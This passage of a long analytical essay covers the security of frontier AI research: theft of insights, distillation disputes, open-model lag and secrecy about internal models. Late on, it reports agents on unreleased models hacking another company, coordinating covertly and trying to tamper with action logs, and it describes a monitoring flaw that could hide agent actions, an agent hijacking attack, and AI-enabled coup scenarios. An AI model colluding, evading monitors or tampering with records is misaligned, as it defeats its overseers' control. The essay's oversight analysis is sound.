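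A model that can do AI research might also work out the missing methods by experiment. None of these sources shows that it can, and the closest evidence is indirect. The Decoder describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented steps. METR gave six AI models an advanced version of the training code and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The best result came from Opus 4.8, which made the training about 1.5 percent faster, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 1 percent. METR estimated that human contributors spent about $2,500 worth of time on each 1 percent improvement.

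That task was harder than rediscovery in one respect, because the volunteers had already used up the easy ideas, whereas a thief behind the leader would still have some easy ones to find. Developers have also released stronger models since then. The results suggest rediscovery could be slow and expensive, but they don't rule it out.

The same contest shows how much a written record can save. The volunteers' 33-fold improvement equals about 350 gains of 1 percent, which would cost nearly $900,000 at METR's estimate. The real cost was probably lower, because early gains tend to be easier. Anyone can now read the 82 steps and get the same improvement for almost nothing. A thief with a research model has less need for stolen methods, but would still save a great deal of compute by having them.

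### What it takes to protect an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, which correspond to RAND's levels for weights. Each includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security, such as strong logins and encryption |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; procedures for departing staff |
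| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments; monitoring for unusual behaviour; no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | Separate encryption for each compartment; shielded facilities; limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Physically isolated compartments; security clearances; no remote work |

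The levels are based on a literature review and the judgements of 20 specialists. Ten attended a two-day workshop in May 2025, and the rest took part separately. They rated which attacks different adversaries could carry out and how well defences would work. The researchers then compared the ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strong. Most participants worked in security, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise. The full feasibility scores are missing from the appendix cited for them, so readers can't see how much the specialists disagreed. The workshop also took place before AI did much of the leading companies' research.

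The experts were most worried about people. Staff may reveal an insight in conversation, at a conference or after moving to a competitor, often without realising it is sensitive. Some of the 44 routes the study lists are open even to amateurs, because they depend more on staff mistakes or poor procedures than on the attacker's skill.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that nobody has all of it. The study gives the example of Dr Chen, a researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how the data affects another team's secret training recipe. With no compartments, a colleague posts the whole recipe in a channel that dozens of people can read. At level 1, the company's systems are better protected, but any employee can still open the recipe. At level 2, Chen's manager asks the other team, which sends a summary. At level 3, the summary leaves out the techniques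 themselves and goes through a monitored channel.

At level 4, two people must approve the request, and Chen's copy carries a hidden marker so the company can trace a leak. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator passes on her question, and two people deliver the answer on a physical storage device. A spy on her team would learn almost nothing about the recipe, so a foreign state would have to infiltrate each compartment.

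The top two levels would also change researchers' lives outside the office. At level 4, they need approval for foreign travel, work remotely only from approved fixed locations and submit to searches when they leave secure areas. Those with the most sensitive access must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure, and the company reviews papers and posts that might touch on its secrets. At level 5, researchers can discuss insights only in approved places, may have to live on site and can work in only one of the most sensitive compartments. Access may be limited to people with one country's security clearance, which would exclude many foreign researchers. Even these measures could only plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

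Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, objects that compartmentalisation leaves fewer people to look at each problem and so may slow research. The workshop participants mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strict security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether a company's insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption. Intelligence specialists mostly considered shielded rooms and similar physical measures essential, while some cybersecurity specialists thought them unnecessary or too expensive.

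Faster research makes it harder to decide whether to build a level 5 facility. The facility can take years to build, and no single secret that lasts three weeks would justify it. A company that continuously produced such secrets might still need one, but it would have to start building before it knew what the secrets were worth.

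## How capabilities spread without theft

Premise 5 is that proliferation does more harm once AI can do AI research. Capabilities can spread without theft. On December 3, 2026, anyone could download a model about as capable as the best one on sale three months earlier. Trailing developers also learn from published papers, the people they hire and the answers that leading models give to paying customers. Better protection against theft doesn't prevent capabilities from spreading in any of these ways.

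### Papers, people and proof that something works

Sometimes a developer can match a rival's capability knowing little more than that the method works. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 but kept most of the training method secret. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). Because DeepSeek published the weights, any other developer could study a working reasoning model.

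Staff who change jobs take methods with them, sometimes to another country. Helen Toner, the head of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, described this route in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). At present, such moves probably do more to keep American companies level with each other than to help China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

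A follower could also discover the missing methods independently. The same Epoch article argues that developers with little compute are unlikely to out-invent those with a lot. OpenAI and Google produced modern transformer-based language models, reasoning models and scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model gains from more compute. If that pattern holds, followers will rely mostly on replication, and distillation is one of the cheapest ways to replicate.

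### How distillation works

To distil one model (the teacher) into another (the student), a developer first writes many questions in the areas where it wants the student to improve. It sends them to the teacher and keeps the good answers. In mathematics and programming, software can sort the answers by checking the result or running the code. The developer then trains the student to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time, much as a model learns to predict ordinary text in pre-training. Reinforcement learning often follows, so that the student can practise without the teacher.

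Distillation is a standard technique. Toner points out that Google makes its cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics often distil commercial models for research. The leading American AI companies forbid customers from distilling their models to build competing products.

Nathan Lambert's newsletter, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, distinguishes today's practice from the method that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every possible token a probability. In the 2015 method, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. If p_k is the teacher's probability for token k and q_k is the student's, training minimises

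−Σ p_k · log q_k

A paying customer usually sees only the token x that the teacher picked, and so has to minimise −log q_x instead. Averaged over many samples, this is the same quantity, so the customer can in principle learn the same thing but needs many more answers to do it.

Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for its Fable model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). At that price, a billion tokens would cost $50,000, while developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

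When one model is trained on another's answers, style transfers most easily. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters often thought these models' answers were as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and reasoning, the models hardly improved unless the training data covered very similar tasks. Starting from a better pre-trained model helped much more than adding ChatGPT answers. A developer therefore still has to get most of a model's general knowledge from pre-training, either by using its own compute or by starting from someone else's open model.

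Step-by-step reasoning transfers better than knowledge, because a modest number of examples can get reinforcement learning started. A student model that solves one problem in 10,000 by itself almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. If the teacher's worked solutions raise its success rate to one in ten, it can keep improving by practising. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, considers this the main benefit of training on a frontier model's output.

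Long tasks are harder to distil than short ones. If a student model has a 1 percent chance at each step of doing something absent from the teacher's examples, it has a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps, and it may not be able to recover. One remedy is to let the student attempt the task and have the teacher grade each step. This is easiest when the developer can see the teacher's output probabilities, which anyone can do with an open-weight model. Lambert suggests in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them.

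In AI research, distillation should pass on coding and debugging skills fairly well. It should be worse at passing on judgement about which experiments to run, because software can't check that judgement quickly and the teacher model may not have much of it. Outsiders also can't distil a research model that its developer never sells.

### The dispute over Chinese distillation

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported distillation by Chinese companies in February 2026. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

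The American government then took up the accusation. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote to federal agencies about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). In July, days after Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3, an American official said Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable to build it (WDEZ's *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026)).

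The longest list of allegations is in a September security advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and used unofficial resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

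China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that distillation was common practice, including in the United States (KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*). It had responded the same way in July to claims about Kimi K3. CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that companies in both countries distil. The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*.

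The ministry is right that Americans distil each other's models too. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output in training (Engadget, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, 2026). The American company Thinking Machines also used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. But Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so Thinking Machines didn't need thousands of disguised accounts to use it.

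Chinese companies almost certainly distilled American models, but it is much less clear how much they gained. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. However, a billion tokens cost so little that a company might well buy them for a small improvement.

Some of the dates in the advisory don't fit either. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those models include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek released later versions of both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have got only the period wrong.

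The claim about Kimi K3 is more plausible but more limited. Claude Fable 5 had been on public sale for about five weeks when Moonshot released K3 on July 16, 2026. That was enough time to use Fable's answers in post-training, but not to build a 2.8-trillion-parameter model around them.

Toner told the senators that the public evidence doesn't show how much distillation contributes, but that distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. Beren thinks losing access to American models would not hamper them greatly. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent developers such as Moonshot, because the big technology companies have plenty of their own data. These are informed opinions that a developer could test by training the same model with and without answers from American models, but no Chinese company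 has published such a comparison.

American companies can make distillation less useful. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' suggestions, which include limiting how much of a model's reasoning suspected distillers see and switching them to a weaker model without telling them. An honest customer who uses a model heavily could come under suspicion and get worse answers without knowing why. Toner also warns that countermeasures will obstruct some legitimate use. A developer that loses access to Claude can still distil the best open models.

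### How far behind open models are

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, then found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of them. By this generous standard, the average lag was four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher central score, the four-month average rose to six.

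The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). He counts the days from when a proprietary model on public sale first matched an open model's score to when the open model's weights were released. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the current leading open model, was 64 days behind on November 4, 2026. The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so by December 3 it had reached 93 days. Release-day figures therefore make open models look closer to proprietary ones than they usually are. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

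Estimates of how far open-weight models lag depend a lot on the test. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports this figure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

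| Estimate | Data from | Basis | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Combined score from many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Up to September 1, 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months, or 6 for American models |

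80,000 Hours' figure of about six and a half months is how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, whether open or closed. It still belongs in the same range because most of the best open models are Chinese.

Most of these tests use public benchmarks, which developers can tune their models to do well on. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies. The paper warns that some hosts may run the models badly, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, I would treat three months as at most the low end of a range that goes up to ten.

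### The lead that outsiders can't see

All of these estimates compare models that the public can use. Developers often run a new model on their own research before they release it, and Epoch AI notes that the leading companies don't always release their most capable models at all. The lag behind the best model in existence is therefore longer:

lag behind the leader's internal model = public lag + time the leader uses its model before release

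If open models are three months behind public ones and the leader keeps each new model in-house for two months, someone who downloads an open model is five months behind the leader's newest internal model. The internal lead can be substantial. Zvi points out that OpenAI's own figures for how well its models predict text show a further gap between GPT-6.2, its best public model, and the next internal one.

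A company such as Moonshot also has its models before anyone else does, so it is somewhat closer to the leader than its published weights are. A state that works with such a company would therefore lag the leader by less than a terrorist group that relies on the published weights.

### Whether automation widens or narrows the lag

A follower's lag can shrink while the leader pulls further ahead. The follower is always covering ground that the leader covered earlier, perhaps at a slower pace. For each month that passes,

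change in lag = 1 − (follower's multiplier now ÷ leader's multiplier when it covered the same ground)

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader, and both companies are moving at the same pace. Then, on the same day, AI makes the leader twice as fast and the follower 1.5 times as fast.

| Months after the speed-up | Lag in months | Gap in months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
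| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 5 | 10 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 |

For four months the follower catches up on work the leader did at the old pace, so the lag shrinks. Then it reaches work the leader did at double speed, and the lag grows by about a week each month. The gap in progress grows throughout. If Anthropic's pace doubled over the past year, as METR estimates, a short lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro is weak evidence that open models are keeping up.

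Estimates differ on whether open models are catching up with closed ones. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Epoch's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four. In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin extended the shrinking gap on one popular index and found that it would reach zero on December 3, 2026. He didn't believe it, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka's figure for the lag on December 3 was 93 days, on a different index by the same testing company.

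Leaders have better research agents, which they can keep to themselves. In a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher would have given up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its staff, rather than lose the best coding agents for three months. By Greenblatt's formula, losing that much compute would slow software progress by about 15 percent, and losing that many staff by about 25 percent. If the researchers imagined falling back on older agents, these figures roughly measure what a follower loses by using an open model a few months behind. Leaders also have more chips and more customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models continuously on user feedback.

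Followers can speed up their research by buying access to the leader's AI agents. The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and improve its internal software. Training is also getting cheaper, as Magic's results showed, and a better teacher model produces better answers to distil. Research agents can reproduce published methods faster than people can. All of this helps a follower less if the leader publishes little and keeps its best agents off the market, so the lag depends partly on what leaders choose to sell.

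### When anyone can download an AI researcher

In August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work. If open models trail by three to ten months, an open model with similar skill would appear between November 2026 and June 2027. That is a rough guess, because none of the lag estimates directly measures skill at AI research, and some of the Claude models doing the work in August may not have been public.

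Publishing the weights of a model that speeds up AI research would let anyone remove its safeguards and run it unobserved, as a thief could. If the model proves more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can stop offering the weights but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Anyone who downloads an open model also needs the hardware to run it. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 AI chips. An analyst told Ji and Pedone (*Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*) that the racks it needs cost $4 million to $6 million each. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. The four-month lag that Mozilla reports therefore applies to people who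 use open models through a hosting service, not to those who run one at home.

Hosting makes the model affordable, though. Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens. At 500,000 output tokens per researcher-day, an AI researcher would cost $7.50 a day for output alone, and $1 million would pay for about 365 of them for a year. A hosting company can cut off a dangerous customer, but several companies may offer the same model, and some will be less careful than others.

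A small group could improve an open model by post-training it or by distilling another model into it. Like a thief with few chips, it couldn't run many large experiments. But the holders of an open model can pool their work, whereas a thief has to hide the stolen copy. If a university finds a better way to train an open model, it can publish the result, and everyone else who has the model can benefit, including a dangerous group that could never have paid for the work. This is closer to the world Hanson expected in 2008, in which many groups contribute small improvements.

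Open models also reduce what a thief can gain. If a free model is three months behind the best public one, a thief who steals the public one gets a lead of about three months over people using the free one. Only an unreleased model would be worth much more than that. The more easily research ability spreads legally, the weaker the motive to steal it, so premise 5 is partly in tension with premise 4.

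### Restricting the spread or preparing for it

The case for restriction is strongest for capabilities that could kill a great many people before anyone could respond, such as those of the self-improving agents that worry Clymer and colleagues. Even a delay of several months could matter a lot, because a single release would give everyone the capability. Anthropic has long argued that open-weight models lack adequate safeguards against cyberattacks and biological misuse.

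Restrictions on open models are hard to enforce when the best ones come from another country. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House hinted at sanctions and at banning American companies from using Chinese models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed a letter opposing limits on open models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. A ban might stop American companies from using Chinese models, but a criminal who had already downloaded one would still have it.

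When a developer first reaches a new AI capability, only a few organisations can afford it. The cost then falls until almost anyone can. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, Toner calls the time in between an adaptation buffer, and argues that governments should use it to strengthen society's defences instead of trying to permanently stop the capability from spreading.

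Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University also favour resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Email filters and web browsers are better placed to stop the fraud, whichever model wrote the message. They add that non-proliferation would concentrate powerful AI in a few companies, where a single failure could affect everyone.

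During a cyberattack in 2026, Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The company then defended itself with GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, as @IT recounts. A rule that kept open-weight models from attackers would also have kept Hugging Face from using GLM.

The two sides disagree largely about time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, which leaves time to adapt. If AI research is speeding up sharply, that time may be only as long as open models take to catch up, plus however long the leading developer kept the capability in-house. Five to ten months might be enough to find and fix a lot of vulnerable software, especially if defenders get the new model first. It is not enough to build vaccine factories or refit the ventilation in public buildings. Preparation is therefore a convincing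 defense against most cyberattacks, but it is weak against a new pathogen unless governments start before the capability exists.

Restriction also has a downside if the main danger is a single company or government with no equal. An open model gives rivals and outside researchers some of the same ability, though not the same number of chips. How well this checks the leader depends on the pace of progress. In the accelerating example from Chan and colleagues' model, a three-month lag leaves the follower's software about 1.7 times less efficient than the leader's in month 6, but about 12 times less efficient in month 17. Open models that far behind would keep the leader in check through most of the acceleration, but would largely stop doing so in the last few months.

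Commercial pressure may weaken the check sooner. Meta once published its leading models but has kept its recent Muse Spark closed. Moonshot tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen model. According to @IT's summary, the analysis firm RedMonk found that developers are waiting longer to publish a model's weights after announcing it, and that their reasons are now more often commercial than safety-related.

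## Why developers may hide their best models, and what it costs

Some developers of open models now wait longer before publishing the weights. A developer of closed models can go further and keep its best model off the market. Premise 4 includes the claim that automating AI research makes this more tempting, because a model that can do research is useful to its owner even without customers.

### Selling a model or putting it to work

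A developer that sells access to its best model uses chips that could otherwise run AI researchers or experiments. It also helps its rivals, who can use the model in their own research or distil it. In 2025 these drawbacks looked small beside the benefits of selling. Transformer reported that companies had to show their best work, since their valuations depended on investors believing they had a technical edge. Davidson told the publication that this might change once AI systems drove most of the research, and that keeping the newest models private could then become the norm.

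An example with made-up figures shows when keeping a model in-house might be worth the lost revenue. Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion a month more than the model it replaces. Suppose also that each month the developer keeps it in-house, rivals fall half a month further behind, because they continue their own research but can't use or distil the new model. The developer would pay $400 million for each extra month of lead, where a month of lead means a month of progress at the old pace. The table shows the result of waiting three months.

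| Progress multiplier | Lead kept | Lead in ordinary progress | Value of that lead | Revenue forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 months | 1.5 months | $0.6 billion | $3 billion |
| 2 | 1.5 months | 3 months | $1.2 billion | $3 billion |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 7.5 months | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| 10 | 1.5 months | 15 months | $6 billion | $3 billion |

In general, waiting pays if

f × m × v > R

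where f is the lead kept per month of waiting, m is the progress multiplier, v is the value of a month of ordinary progress and R is the extra monthly revenue from selling. Here the two sides are equal at a multiplier of 5. At 2, METR's central estimate for Anthropic this autumn, the developer would lose $1.8 billion by waiting. The break-even point could be far from 5 with other figures. R would probably rise with m as well, because an old model loses customers sooner when competitors improve faster.

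The table also leaves out the effect on chips. Keeping a model from customers frees chips for research now, but lower revenue means fewer chips later. Suppose the missing $3 billion leaves the developer with a fifth fewer chips for a year, which reduces both its AI researchers and its experiments by a fifth. Under Greenblatt's formula, a multiplier of 10 would fall to 8. Over the year, the developer would lose 24 months of ordinary progress, more than the 15 it kept by waiting. A company that pays for its chips from sales can't hide its models for long, but one with large reserves or government backing might be able to.

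A close competitor further weakens the incentive to hide a model. If the second-best developer is a month behind and sells its model immediately, everyone can distil that model instead, and the leader protects little by waiting longer than a month. A developer that hides its model also loses customer feedback it could use in training. A company with nothing to show may struggle to recruit, though this matters less as AI takes over more of the work. Developers can compromise by releasing a model a few weeks late or selling a weaker version. A short delay does the developer little harm and is hard for outsiders to detect, so it is probably the most likely form of secrecy.

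### What companies have held back, and why

Most of the researchers Transformer interviewed in 2025 believed that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, said, "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it."

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months. Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya used this example in their 2025 article *The Hidden AI Frontier*, arguing that the most capable systems are increasingly kept inside companies, where few outsiders know what they can do.

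In 2026 companies mostly gave misuse and security as their reasons for restricting models. Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes the Mythos release as a significant jump in the hacking skill of frontier models. Anthropic was concerned about what customers might do with the model, which would have been a concern even if nobody had wanted to steal the weights. OpenAI cited security when it restricted its staff's work on Astra in August. Neither company gave the reason that premise 4 relies on, that a model is worth more doing research than serving customers.

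Companies' secrecy about methods and measurements fits the premise better. Anthropic sells its models but heavily redacted METR's study of the company's research speed-up. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes information about compute and training as commercially sensitive. So far, automation seems to have made companies more secretive about how they make progress than about the models themselves.

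### Risks that begin before release

Most outside scrutiny of a model starts when it goes on sale. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025), a study for the AI testing group Apollo Research, argues that this is too late for a model that does AI research. By then the model may have helped build its successors, and its owner may have gained a great deal of power without outsiders noticing.

Unreleased models have already caused harm outside the company that made them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to work separately, coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with records of their actions. According to IFP, the agents ran on unreleased models and also took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

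Three outside researchers investigated, with two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer, but the researchers themselves acknowledged these limits on their work.

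Outsiders can quickly find weaknesses that staff have missed. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a test that ran from July 21 to August 11, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. They found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not checked the fixes. Customers could not have found these weaknesses, because OpenAI uses the monitoring system internally.

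Outsiders with access to a product can also find its flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought an attacker couldn't exploit them, but when it combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. The product was already available to customers when CAISI attacked it. If OpenAI had kept it in-house, its own staff would have had to find the flaws.

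Keeping a model secret delays its misuse by outsiders, which gives society more time to prepare, but defenders can't use that time unless someone tells them what is coming. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview gave some defenders a head start on fixing software, an advantage they don't get when a developer says nothing.

### How secrecy gives insiders power

If only a few people can use the best AI, they may gain power over everyone else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the extreme case in their 2025 study *AI-enabled coups*. In the past, a group that wanted to seize power needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems could replace many of them. The study warns of systems loyal to a single leader, insiders who build hidden loyalties into systems that others will use, and a small group with exclusive access to AI abilities such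 as hacking and strategic planning.

Secrecy makes these dangers harder to detect, because outsiders can't test a model for hidden loyalties if they don't know it exists. Chan and colleagues add that people with secret access might use it to persuade key decision-makers. IFP similarly argues that the gap between internal and public models could give a company great economic power or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion. It calls these risks speculative but points to many historical cases of companies that sought and used an imbalance of power to cause widespread harm.

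A company that wanted to take over a country would still need influence over the country's police, army and courts, which better software does not automatically provide. The danger is greater if a government's leader controls the AI, because that leader already commands the institutions that would otherwise resist.

Automation may also remove the check that employees provide inside companies today. In July 2026, according to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. If automation leaves only a few people running such companies, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn it could, fewer employees will be able to notice a bad decision, object to it or report it. Compartmentalizing secrets makes this worse, because each remaining employee would know less.

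### Which kinds of openness conflict with security

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), written long before AI did much research, distinguished openness about code, science and data from openness about safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Publishing code and science spreads benefits quickly, but Bostrom thought it could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrives. The leader might then lose the race if it used any safety measure that slowed it down. Openness about safety measures and goals seemed beneficial in both the short and the long term.

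On this view, security and oversight need not conflict much. A company could guard its weights and training methods, which are what a thief wants, and still publish what a model can do, how it tests the model and what has gone wrong, which is most of what the public needs to know.

Automated research makes it harder to separate the information outsiders need from the information that would help a rival. To judge whether an intelligence explosion is near, outsiders need to know how quickly a company's methods are improving and what is limiting them. Chan and colleagues also want data on how companies divide their spending among human staff, experiments and AI researchers. A rival could use much of this information to decide how to use its own chips.

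Companies seem more willing to let outsiders publish evidence about misbehaving models than evidence about why their research is accelerating. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR's October study of the speed-up at Anthropic, however, lacked most of the best evidence. Two studies are a small sample, but this difference is what one would expect if rivals can benefit from evidence about acceleration and not much from evidence about misbehavior.

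### Telling governments what outsiders can't see

A developer could report sensitive information to a government without publishing it. A 2023 executive order by President Biden required American developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of certain safety tests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that the order never required companies to run particular tests or report particular capabilities. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

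California passed its own law that September. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and the state keeps these out of its public records. This partly combines secrecy with oversight, but the companies make the assessments themselves. Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules, including those in California, New York and the European Union, either don't adequately cover the use of AI for internal research or don't specify which measurements to report. A company could comply and still leave officials unaware that its research had sped up tenfold. If officials found out two months late, they would have missed as much progress as the company used to make in 20 months.

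Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies could report confidentially on how they divide their compute, how they use AI in high-stakes decisions and how often AI systems subvert their controls. Governments could combine these reports into industry-wide figures. This would partly protect each company's secrets, but there are so few frontier companies that each could subtract its own numbers and learn something about the others. A combined figure might also hide a sudden acceleration at a single company, so officials would need to see the separate reports.

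Regular reports may also be too slow. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an emergency channel for a government-run AI project, modelled on the American system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, that system cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Private companies could use a similar channel, provided their staff were free to send warnings.

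More reporting also gives officials more power. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent evaluators working inside a company could see sensitive evidence and publish only their conclusions. In September 2026 Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both promised evaluators employee-level access. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

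Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given such access to a team from METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI announced more limited agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the details. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

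| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months |
| Access | Tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others on request |
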